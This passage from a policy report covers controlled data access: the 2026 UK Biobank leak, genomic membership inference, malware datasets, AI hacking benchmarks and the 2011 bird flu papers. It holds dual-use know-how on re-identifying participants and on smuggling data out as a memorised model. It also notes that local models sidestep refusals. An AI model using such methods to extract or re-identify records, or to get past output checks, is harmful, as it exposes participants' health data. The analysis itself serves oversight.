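Buyers also can't see how closely the hidden photographs resemble the ones they will use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors at about one in 1,000 in controlled settings such as passport checks, but says accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure. To find out how well a product works with its street cameras, a police force will have to test it on its own footage.

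## UK Biobank: vetted researchers, a secure platform and the 2026 leak

UK Biobank, a charity, holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers. A hidden test like NIST's wouldn't let researchers explore the data, so UK Biobank chose controlled access. It vetted researchers, made their institutions sign a contract, and from 2021 gradually moved their work onto a secure platform. In April 2026 it learned from an anonymous email that its volunteers' records were for sale on a Chinese marketplace.

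### Why geneticists stopped publishing averages

Until 2008, geneticists often published statistics about the groups they studied. A diabetes team, for example, might post online how common each of several hundred thousand genetic variants was among its patients. Each figure was an average over a large group, so it seemed to reveal nothing about any one patient.

That year, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that it could. They were trying to solve the forensic problem of telling whether one person's DNA is present in a mixture from many people, and a table of averages describes such a mixture. Their method requires the person's genome, which it compares with the averages at many markers, the places where people's genomes differ.

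At each marker, Y is the share of the person's two gene copies that carry a particular variant, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. M is the variant's frequency in the pool, and P is its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. Homer's team calculated |Y − P| − |Y − M| for each marker and added up the results. The value for a marker is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population.

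Suppose P is 0.30 at one marker and a woman has the variant on both copies, so Y is 1. She is one of 100 people in the pool, and the other 99 have the variant exactly as often as the reference population. M is (99 × 0.30 + 1) / 100, or 0.307. The score for this marker is |1 − 0.30| − |1 − 0.307| = 0.700 − 0.693 = 0.007.

That score is useless on its own, because a random pool of 100 people would typically differ from the reference population by about 0.03 at such a marker. But a member of the pool pulls every average slightly towards their own genome, while the chance differences go both ways and mostly cancel out. Membership adds about 0.003 per marker, averaged over people with no, one or two copies of the variant. Over 10,000 independent markers that adds up to about 30, against a typical chance total of about 3 (0.03 × √10,000). Someone outside the pool would score close to zero.

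This test reveals only that the person was in the pool, but if everyone in the pool had the same disease, that reveals a diagnosis. In Homer's experiments, the test worked even for people who contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture.

In August 2008 NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, took statistics of this kind off their public websites. For the next ten years, geneticists had to apply for many tables they had previously been able to download freely. NIH reopened most of them in November 2018 after deciding that the benefit to research outweighed a small risk to participants. It kept the restrictions for sensitive studies, such as those of stigmatised conditions or small, isolated populations.

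### From downloads to a platform

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69. They answered questions, gave samples and let the charity follow their health through their medical records. They also agreed that researchers at universities or companies anywhere in the world could use the data for health research in the public interest.

The June 2026 report by the charity's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026) describes how access to the data changed. From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. Their institutions signed three-year contracts promising to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the project ended. At first, researchers received only the data they needed to test a stated hypothesis. In 2016 and 2017, as UK Biobank added genetic data, it began to allow exploratory projects, which received much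 broader datasets.

UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform to all researchers in September 2021, largely because the whole genomes of 500,000 people were too big to send out. Researchers could use the genomes only on the platform, but they could still download almost all the other data, including hospital diagnoses. UK Biobank made the platform the default only in mid-2024, when it stopped most new downloads. By then more than 4,000 projects had received data, and about 3,000 of them were still running with their own copies.

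UK Biobank had said throughout that it followed the Five Safes. It listed its reviews of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". Reviewing publications is much weaker than an output check, because a paper comes out long after the data have left and contains only what the researchers chose to publish.

The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied, but it let researchers download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for papers. A user could open a table of participants, change it slightly and download the new version as a "result". The contract and a compulsory training course forbade this, but no person or program inspected the files before download.

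UK Biobank already knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it had one. The condition was sensible, but the platform already held hospital diagnoses for the same people. In March 2026, a month before the sale listings came to light, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, complained that there seemed to be no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed the platform against the Five Safes.

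The charity delayed because it estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it had decided to wait for an automated system. *Trust without safeguards*, an article from the BMJ's publisher, calls UK Biobank an outlier among British data services. Other services had long recognised that researchers aren't experts in what a file might disclose, so they had someone else review outputs before release. That criticism seems right. If UK Biobank didn't have the staff to check the outputs of so many users, it could have admitted fewer users, or limited what they could export, until checks were in place.

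### Copies on GitHub

The first leaks were accidents. Many journals require researchers to publish their computer code, and most researchers do so on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Some uploaded the folder containing their code without noticing that it also contained participants' records.

UK Biobank first found such a copy in 2022, its chief executive told participants in a letter, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (Collins, 2026). It got the researcher to remove the data and reminded everyone else of the rules. More copies turned up as more journals asked for code. UK Biobank made training compulsory, built a tool that researchers must run on their code before publishing it, and began searching code websites every day.

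In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, a BMJ editorial by Rocher and Morley, gives these figures.

medConfidential's *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) points out that UK Biobank sent legal notices when it had failed to reach the researcher. The campaigners concluded that UK Biobank doesn't know who its users are, though they allowed that some researchers may have ignored its emails. Either would make it hard to get copies of the data deleted.

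UK Biobank was in a far better position than Duke because it had a contract with every institution that received the data. But about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had still not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. The contract lets UK Biobank audit them, and the Oversight Committee has recommended that it do so. About 1,200 other projects were still entitled to keep their copies in April 2026, the last of them until April 2027.

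### The sale listings

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous emailer, presumably a researcher in China, warned that UK Biobank data were for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace for sales between individuals owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most sellers offered help with analysis or freely downloadable statistics, but three seemed to be selling participants' records.

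The first listing described tables covering all 500,000 participants. Staff posed as buyers, received screenshots from the seller, and matched the data in them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher told UK Biobank that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's details and exported the data. Another listing came from Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.

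The remaining listing's screenshot showed code numbers that UK Biobank had given to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The Beijing researchers contacted the seller themselves, but the dataset they reviewed came from a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank could not explain how the Beijing project's code numbers had got into the listing.

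In another anonymous message on 25 April, someone accused MUMDATA, a Chinese training company, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University, but couldn't link the sample dataset sent with the message to any particular project.

This tracing was possible because UK Biobank gives each project different code numbers for the same participants. The numbers work like the hidden marks that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for catching leaks, and a screenshot was sometimes enough to trace the source. But they helped only after somebody had told UK Biobank where to look. Its own monitoring had not picked up any of the listings, and the independent risk expert on the investigation thought UK Biobank might never have found them without the email.

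The table sets out how each of the Five Safes failed.

| Heading | What UK Biobank relied on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Background checks on institutions and researchers | Unregistered people used colleagues' accounts |
| Safe projects | Approval for health research in the public interest | The records on sale had come from approved projects |
| Safe data | Removing names, addresses and other identifiers | A few known facts can still pick out a participant |
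| Safe settings | A contract, and later the platform | People copied data out of both |
| Safe outputs | Reviewing publications | Nobody inspected the files leaving the platform |

An output check would have been much more likely to prevent the sale than better vetting or stricter login checks, because it applies to any table of participants leaving the platform, whichever account is used. Better vetting would probably not have prevented the sale, because the people who reportedly exported the data from Xiangya and Tongji had never applied for access. Stricter login checks would help somewhat, but a registered researcher who is willing to share an account can usually help a colleague pass those too.

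### What remains uncertain

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Xianyu only carries the advertisements, and sellers deliver the goods elsewhere, such as through a cloud drive, so Alibaba may not be able to see every deal. A company working for UK Biobank also obtained five datasets linked to the listings. Four contained public statistics, but the fifth, from the Tongji listing, seems to have been real participant records. That seller might therefore have supplied the records to someone else before the listings were being watched.

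Most of what UK Biobank knows about the people involved comes from the hospitals, which had an incentive to blame a junior outsider. The committee acknowledged that it had little opportunity to check the hospitals' accounts. It also didn't know why the sellers had done it or who stood to benefit. UK Biobank has obtained the platform's activity logs back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete.

The committee was not very independent either. Three of its five members sit on UK Biobank's board, and one of them chairs the committee that oversees access. Its secretary, the charity's general counsel, was also one of the executives it interviewed. The committee was still quite frank in its report, apologising for UK Biobank's slowness in policing researchers and criticising the executives for taking a week to tell the full board. An outside inquiry might have asked harder questions about why the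 platform had run for more than four years without an output check.

The board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations. Four deal with researchers' access to the data. UK Biobank is to review its entire access process, set up a security team that looks for leaked data, get old downloads deleted and audit a sample of the results, and install an output check. Two others are meant to ensure that the board hears of an incident within 24 hours and that UK Biobank can write to every participant on the same day. Under the remaining three, UK Biobank will commission an outside review of its computer security, commission research into how easily someone could identify participants, and reconsider how much risk it is willing to take.

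### The cost of closing the platform

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, just before a minister told Parliament about the leak, and emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure. The closure stopped any analysis that was running. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference papers and grants with fixed end dates. Collins promised in *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP* that researchers wouldn't pay for storage during the closure or for interrupted jobs, and that projects would get more time.

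Closing the platform did not affect the copies that researchers had downloaded in earlier years. Projects with those copies could apparently continue under their contracts, but the closure interrupted the work of people who had moved to the safer platform, most of whom had followed the rules. Closing it was still reasonable, because anyone with an account could otherwise have repeated what the sellers did.

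At first UK Biobank expected to reopen in early May. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports plans for a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring for anything suspicious. UK Biobank soon dropped the May date and decided to stay closed until it had a proper output check.

By summer, the target for reopening the platform was September. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that at first they would be able to analyse data but not download results. Staff would begin checking files by hand later in the year, with limited capacity, and an automated check would follow by early 2027. Every project would get an extra six months. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists what had to happen before the platform reopened. Outside experts had to confirm that it was secure, the public bodies that supply health records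 had to approve, and each project and institution had to show that it had met its obligations, including deleting old data.

The platform was still shut at the end of September. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on 22 October Collins announced that an independent security company had given its assurance, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" on 16 December and what they would be able to take off the platform.

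So in early December 2026, more than seven months after the closure, a staged return was close or just beginning, but there was no public sign that researchers were back at work. New projects will take longer, because UK Biobank was not accepting applications and hoped to resume in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next data release in the first half of 2027.

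The amount of research lost is hard to estimate. Rocher and Morley credit the data with contributing to more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers, so even a few months' delay must have held up a lot of work. Some of that work will only be late, but some may never be finished, for example where a doctoral student's funding ran out in the summer.

The output check would have disrupted research much less than the closure did if UK Biobank had introduced it earlier. Eighty staff is a lot for a charity, but researchers could have planned around a slow queue for their results, whereas the closure came without warning.

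Few participants withdrew after the leak. UK Biobank contacted about 425,000 of them, and by 22 May it had confirmed 158 withdrawals, or about one in 2,700. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166. The reaction to Care.data, a plan to collect English patients' records centrally, was much stronger. That plan collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people had opted out of wider uses of their data. People who volunteered for a study probably trust it more than patients trust a state plan to collect their records by default. The leak could have a larger effect on recruitment to future studies, which the withdrawal figures don't measure.

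### Can someone recognise a participant?

UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers before researchers see the data. It also hides rare occupations and blurs the faces in brain scans. In his March letter, Collins assured participants that after 14 years there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified".

The *Guardian* had tested this with one participant, who gave its reporters some facts about her health. They used these to find her record in the leaked data. Rocher and Morley describe what she gave them as "just two easily known facts". Collins replied that confidentiality had not failed, since the participant had chosen to share the information, and advised participants to be careful about what they reveal online.

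This reply misses the point of the test, because a former partner, an employer or a neighbour might know the same facts about someone who, unlike the participant, hadn't agreed to take part. medConfidential adds that a code number links each person's records, so anyone who recognises one hospital visit can read about all the others.

A rough calculation shows why so few facts can be enough to identify a participant's record. According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), the minister said the data for sale included sex and the month and year of birth. The volunteers were born over about 34 years, which makes roughly 800 combinations of sex and month and year of birth, with about 600 participants in each. Suppose that one person in 2,000 has a certain operation in a given month. On average, about 0.3 other participants would then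 share a participant's sex, month and year of birth, and month of operation, so someone who knew those facts would find a single matching record about three times in four.

The same numbers give some support to UK Biobank. Only about one in 50 British people of the right age joined the study. Perhaps 15 people across the country would match those three facts, so someone who doesn't know whether their neighbour took part can't be sure that a matching record is the neighbour's. A few more facts would usually confirm whose record it is, and many participants have told their family and friends that they joined. The risk of identification is therefore fairly low when a stranger picks records at random, and much higher when someone looks up a person they know.

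The absence of known victims doesn't prove there are none, since someone who looked up an ex-wife's medical history would have no reason to report it. But the *Guardian*'s test covered only one person, who was willing to help, so it can't show what share of participants are easy to find.

Under UK law, data can be personal even if an organisation calls them de-identified. Rocher and Morley cite the data protection regulator's guidance, which treats data as personal if someone could identify people in them using public sources and ordinary investigative techniques. The regulator's criminal investigators have asked UK Biobank about the sale to establish whether a third party committed an offence. That offence concerns personal data, so the investigators are at least considering whether these records qualify.

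By June UK Biobank had moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. The Oversight Committee still considered it unlikely that anyone would identify a participant, but conceded that there was "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the question. It wants the new research to cover rare diseases, social media posts and the latest AI models, which can search for and combine scattered facts much faster than a person can.

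### New rules, and models trained on health records

On 2 July, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the guidance the government had promised when it announced the leak. It covers how organisations that hold human genomic data and receive government funding should decide on applications, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when an applicant is abroad. Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) reports that the guidance is built around the Five Safes.

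UK Biobank already claimed to follow the Five Safes when the data leaked, so the guidance will probably achieve little unless someone outside each organisation checks how it applies them. The guidance's focus on genomic data is also a little odd, because the listings offered health records and protein measurements, while whole genomes were the only type of data that UK Biobank had never let anyone download.

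Other proposals focus on what happens after an application is approved. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that oversight should continue as long as people use the data, and that activity logs are useful only if an institution has to answer for what they show. UK Biobank's experience supports this, because the company that runs its platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

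Even a good platform can't rule out misuse by authorised users. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, published by *Nature*, makes this point and calls for an international agreement with real-time audits and penalties. A user can always photograph the screen, for example, but stealing 500,000 records that way would be slow, so the platform still provides valuable protection.

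Trained models are a more serious gap, because they are legitimate results that may contain participants' records. The Oversight Committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those records. It thought UK Biobank needed to review this risk quickly, but did not propose a rule.

A model can also reveal who was in its training data without reproducing any records. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues showed this for several kinds of machine learning model, which tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on. Someone who already has a person's record can therefore check whether the model fits it suspiciously well, which is similar to Homer's reasoning.

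NIH has gone further than UK Biobank with its interim rule restricting who may have generative models trained on its genomic data, and for how long. This is the safer choice while nobody can reliably tell what a model has memorised. But it also means that other scientists can't examine the model behind a published result, and the next team has to apply for the data and train its own.

NIH's rule also depends heavily on researchers' honesty. A model is as easy to copy as a spreadsheet, and 700 institutions failed to confirm to UK Biobank that they had deleted their spreadsheets. The rule is written for generative tools, but a model that only predicts who will develop a disease can also reveal who was in its training data.

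UK Biobank could enforce a similar rule more easily than NIH can for downloaded data, because it could keep the models on its platform along with the data. Researchers could then publish a model's predictions and accuracy while its weights stayed on the platform.

If UK Biobank does release model weights, it will need a way to test them first. Its staff could try to extract known records from a model, although a failed attempt wouldn't prove that nobody else could succeed. Researchers could also train models with differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise during training so that no single person's record can change the model much. This gives a mathematical guarantee but usually makes the model less accurate, and accuracy tends to fall most for rare diseases and small groups.

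Someone who wanted to steal the data could also deliberately train a model to memorise a table of participants, then ask to export the model as a research result. An output check that looks only for rows of patient data would probably let it through.

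## Malware collections: sharing features and disabled files

Some publishers of malware collections let anyone download their data, but release only measurements taken from malicious programs or copies changed so that they won't run. Other collections hold live malware and try to control who uses it, as UK Biobank did with its data, by giving it only to people who register or receive an invitation.

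### Why defenders need so many files

Antivirus companies use machine learning to spot malware that nobody has catalogued yet. The software learns from examples of malicious and harmless programs, which have to be recent because attackers keep changing their tools. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) puts the training sets of commercial detectors at tens to hundreds of millions of files. Most academics had no such data and tested their methods on small or private collections, so nobody could compare the results.

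Measuring false alarms also takes many files. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would raise about 1,000 false alarms on a computer with 100,000 of them, so companies want much lower rates. If the target is one in 100,000, a test on 100,000 harmless files would produce about one false alarm, but could easily produce none or three by chance. The 2.8 million harmless files in SOREL-20M's test set would produce about 28, give or take five.

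Publishing the files themselves is risky. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, worried about promoting live malware to people who weren't used to handling it safely. File hosts may also block access to the files. According to *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers*, Mediafire suspended public access to the samples of Contagio, a malware research blog, after a Google service flagged them as "harmful".

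The harmless files cause more of the legal trouble because copyright often prevents researchers from republishing ordinary programs, while malicious ones circulate freely. Researchers can get both kinds from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, but its terms forbid them to share the files.

### Features, disabled copies and live samples

Anderson and Roth, who worked at the security company Endgame, avoided these problems by not publishing any programs. Their dataset, EMBER, describes 1.1 million Windows files by their features, such as a file's size, the system functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs. Researchers can use the features to compare detectors or to see how quickly a detector goes out of date, but not to test a new kind of feature or to train a neural network that reads the raw file.

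EMBER also gives each file's hash, which someone with the right VirusTotal subscription can use to download the original file. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) notes that the 1.1 terabytes of files behind EMBER's 2018 version are available this way. *RS-Del* (2023) used published hashes to get malware for its experiments from VirusShare, a public repository.

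The successor to EMBER includes code that downloads the original files for anyone with a VirusTotal key. EMBER leaves the hosting to others, as LAION does with its list of links. VirusTotal can refuse a customer, whereas most of the websites on LAION's list were open to everyone.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes this newer version, which covers 3.2 million files in six formats. It includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. Training a detector on the features alone was enough to show that it handled these files less well. The detector rated a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time in the ordinary test, but 95.4% of the time when the malware came from the challenge set, which means about 15 times as many mistakes.

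In December 2020 the antivirus company Sophos and its partner ReversingLabs released SOREL-20M, which has features for 19.7 million Windows files and complete but disabled copies of the 9.9 million malicious ones. Anyone can download it under its terms of use. Researchers can look for new features in the malware, but they can't check whether harmless programs share them, because the publishers left those programs out for intellectual property reasons. They also can't run the disabled malware to see what it does.

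Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) says the files were disabled to prevent people from running them by accident. This addresses the careless users Anderson and Roth had in mind. Sophos AI also expected that an attacker would need skill and time to get the files working, but conceded that a skilled one might learn techniques from them or reuse them.

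Repositories of live malware vary a lot in how carefully they choose their users. VirusShare admits people by invitation "for safety reasons" and can revoke their access, but anyone can request an invitation by email, and VirusShare says it serves "the morbidly curious" as well as researchers. MalwareBazaar's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* promises unlimited free downloads, though it limits one download method to 2,000 files a day because of the cost. It also reports more than 500 daily users and says the repository's data have helped police take down criminal networks.

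AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, is stricter. Its *Access Conditions* require a faculty member or someone else in a permanent post to commit to the terms, which forbid commercial use and unauthorised sharing. AndroZoo is the only one of these collections that gives researchers both malicious and harmless apps in working form. It does this by vetting applicants and leaving them to work out what copyright law allows.

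| Collection | Files | What users get | Who can get it | Main limit for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (2018) | 1.1 million | Features and hashes | Anyone | No original files |
| EMBER2024 | 3.2 million | Features, hashes and download code | Anyone, but the originals need a VirusTotal key | No original files without that key |
| SOREL-20M | 19.7 million | Features, and disabled copies of the malware | Anyone | Malware won't run, and harmless files are missing |
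| VirusShare | 41.7 million in early 2025 | Live malware | People with an invitation | No harmless files |
| MalwareBazaar | 1.1 million | Live malware | Anyone | No harmless files |
| AndroZoo | 27.4 million | Original apps, harmless and malicious | Applicants with a permanent academic or employee behind them | Android only |

### Do attackers already have the material?

Sophos AI defended SOREL-20M mainly by arguing that attackers had other sources that were "easier, faster and more cost effective to use". That defence is sufficient only if the same people can get equally useful malware elsewhere and the dataset adds nothing else that an attacker would want.

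There is strong evidence that live malware is easy to get elsewhere, so an attacker would have little reason to start from the disabled files in SOREL-20M. MalwareBazaar gives away live samples and asks contributors to send only ones from the past ten days. University of the Pacific's *Malware Samples for Students* lists several more sources, at least one of which gives immediate access to anyone who registers. The newest files in SOREL-20M were about 20 months old when it came out, and Sophos AI expected that most antivirus products would recognise the files and that the servers controlling them had gone.

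The argument is weaker on what the dataset adds. Sophos AI also says that collecting large numbers of labelled samples is "both expensive and challenging", which is why researchers needed its help. Both claims can be true, because an attacker may need only one program that works, while a researcher needs millions with reliable labels. But someone training a model to get malware past detectors needs much the same data as the researcher, and SOREL-20M provides the labels and scale that this person may otherwise struggle to get.

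Joyce and colleagues used a language model to help sort a sample of the papers citing the original EMBER. They classed 18.1% as offensive security research, such as ways to evade detectors, and 36.2% as defensive. Anderson and Roth had wanted people to study attacks on detectors, since defenders need to know how their products fail. The count covers only published papers, so it can't show what criminals did with the data.

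The challenge set in EMBER2024 raises a similar problem on a small scale. All of its malware was already on VirusTotal, but finding the files that every product initially missed required collecting new submissions daily for 64 weeks and checking them again later. The resulting list is new information that could help someone copy what worked. At least five products could detect each file by the time the team labelled it, which makes the list less useful to an attacker.

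It would be very hard to trace an attack back to SOREL-20M because the same malware was circulating elsewhere, so the lack of reported misuse is weak evidence about whether the release caused harm. The benefits are easier to see, since *Leveraging Uncertainty* used SOREL-20M to study very low false alarm rates, which required the largest collections available. The case for publishing the disabled files looks good, but the risk from the labels is mostly unmeasured.

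Other publishers should be careful about reusing this argument. Each release becomes one of the "other sources" that the next publisher can cite, so a series of releases can add up to a large change even if each adds little. The argument is also stronger for malware than for data that only researchers could have produced, because attackers wrote the malware and would still have it if every repository closed.

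### Security tests for AI agents

Researchers have released several tests of AI agents' hacking skills as openly as EMBER. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects, mostly open-source programs written in C or C++. The agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Anyone can download the tasks and the scoring code.

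Wang and colleagues used only public flaws that developers had fixed at least three months earlier. Their agents also found 34 previously unreported flaws. The team told the developers and said it would withhold the inputs that trigger these flaws until a fix came out or 90 days had passed.

These are sensible precautions, but a published fix doesn't protect people who haven't installed it. Wang and colleagues write that attackers routinely study fixes to attack systems that lack them. They also found that 18 of the fixes were incomplete, and one of those flaws still affected the latest version of its software. The added risk was still probably small, because 1,368 of the 1,507 flaws came from ARVO, an existing collection that packages flaws so that others can reproduce them.

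The same group's next test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), adds defence. Agents must find a flaw without a description, prove that it is real and then repair it. The group argues that testing repair supports defenders, but acknowledges that the same abilities could make attacks easier. This test is also open, and its 920 tasks are built from flaws that developers had already disclosed and fixed.

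Agents improved quickly on these tasks. With a budget of $10 a task, the best agent in the first round completed 22.6% of 615 tasks. In a later round on the full set, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 65.9%. The tasks weren't identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. A release decision based on agents' poor performance on these tasks would have been out of date within months.

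Open release also risks contaminating the scores. Both teams compared models' results on flaws disclosed before and after the models' training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. This is only mildly reassuring, because there were few newer flaws to test. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 21.7% of the older tasks in CyberGym-E2E and 13.0% of the newer ones, a gap that could be due to chance or memorisation. Anthropic and other developers now report CyberGym scores for their models, which gives them a reason to train on similar tasks. The security company depthfirst warns in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that public benchmarks can have "short half lives" once many people adopt them.

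### When the test is also training data

A developer could use CyberGym's tasks for training as well as testing, because each has a known answer and an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the scores, depends on such checks. Shi and colleagues also automated much of the work of turning old flaws into new tasks, so the supply can keep growing.

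*KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) was meant for training from the start. It pairs 8,504 plain-language requests with the matching commands for attack and defence tools on Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security professionals. The team set aside 5,000 pairs for evaluation and released the other 3,504 as training data, with a scoring method that can reward a model without running its commands.

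Li and colleagues started with a security model of 8 billion parameters. Without hints, it got the whole command right 19.7% of the time before training and 32.2% afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model with 685 billion parameters, scored 33.0%. By this report's definition, the training pairs are probably capability data, at least for the attack tools, although carrying out an attack takes much more than writing one correct command.

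Li and colleagues also tested models with the tools' official manuals in the prompt, which gives a rough measure of marginal risk. Given the manuals for 20 candidate tools, including the right one, the untrained small model got 67.2% of commands exactly right, so the public documentation helped it far more than the training data did. Training may still matter to someone who doesn't know which tools to look up, or who wants a model that works without the manuals.

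The results also show a limit to relying on AI companies to refuse dangerous requests. Claude Opus 5 answered only 73.5% of the test questions, and Li and colleagues suggest that its provider's safety restrictions were part of the reason. Someone who trains a small model on their own computer can avoid such restrictions. But Li and colleagues have a good reason to want local models, because security teams often can't send details of their systems to an outside company.

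The researchers could have published the test and offered the training pairs only to vetted applicants, as AndroZoo does with its apps. That would have kept the data from some careless or malicious users, but it would also have made it harder for small security teams without an academic sponsor to get. Because the researchers generated the pairs from public manuals with a commercially available model, a determined group could probably have made its own.

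## Pathogen data: from the 2011 bird flu papers to data tiers for AI training

Unlike malware, some of the most worrying data about viruses exist only because a researcher did an experiment, so withholding them can make a much bigger difference. In 2011 and again in 2013, scientists tried to announce a dangerous discovery without publishing the details, but both times they had no good way to share those details with colleagues who needed them. In 2026, researchers proposed a permanent system for such data, because AI models can now learn from them too.

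### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. It did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin led separate NIH-funded teams that made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets because their infection resembles human flu in some respects. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

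The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. The board had no legal power over the journals, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In December 2011 it recommended that they publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

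The members explained their reasons in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Their decision was unanimous, and they called it "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences". In 2005 NSABB had supported open publication of research on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, according to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). Six of the members later wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* (Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, 2013) that they knew of no earlier life science paper that had been redacted for security reasons.

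The board hoped to warn the world that bird flu could adapt to mammals without revealing how to make it do so. But the people who monitor wild flu viruses wanted the details so they could look for similar changes in samples from birds and patients. The journals agreed to consider removing details from the papers only if flu researchers and surveillance teams had another way to get the full versions, and the government began working on a system to provide them.

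### Why nobody could share the details selectively

In February 2012 WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including both lead researchers and editors from the two journals. Under tight security they read the full and the cut versions of the papers, and concluded that cutting them wasn't workable because somebody would have had to decide who qualified for the full text, which organisation would judge the requests, and how to keep the text confidential once laboratories in many countries had it. US and Dutch export rules on sensitive information were another obstacle, according to *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service.

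Some participants also doubted that the cuts would protect much. The teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. If that was right, the cuts would mainly have kept the details from people without much expertise, who would have struggled to use them anyway.

Restricting the papers would also have been diplomatically awkward, because it meant telling countries that supply virus samples that they couldn't see what foreign laboratories had found. These countries, where bird flu circulates, send the samples under a WHO agreement, adopted only the year before, that is supposed to give them a share of the benefits. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought that WHO's wish to protect this agreement and the number of scientists in the room both tilted the meeting against restrictions (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends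 moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012)). Everyone there agreed that selective sharing couldn't be set up quickly, but Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, did not support publishing in full.

### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. Fouchier had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways, not when the animals caught it through the air. The members also heard new findings about how the virus was evolving in nature and received a classified security briefing. When members asked about the system for sharing details with vetted scientists, officials said they were still looking for one.

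This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and, by 12 votes to 6, supported publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers wouldn't help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the viruses described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation on pandemics.

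The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's altered viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain and that the paper would be directly useful to someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along other routes and existing surveillance was too slow to detect a fast-spreading strain before it spread.

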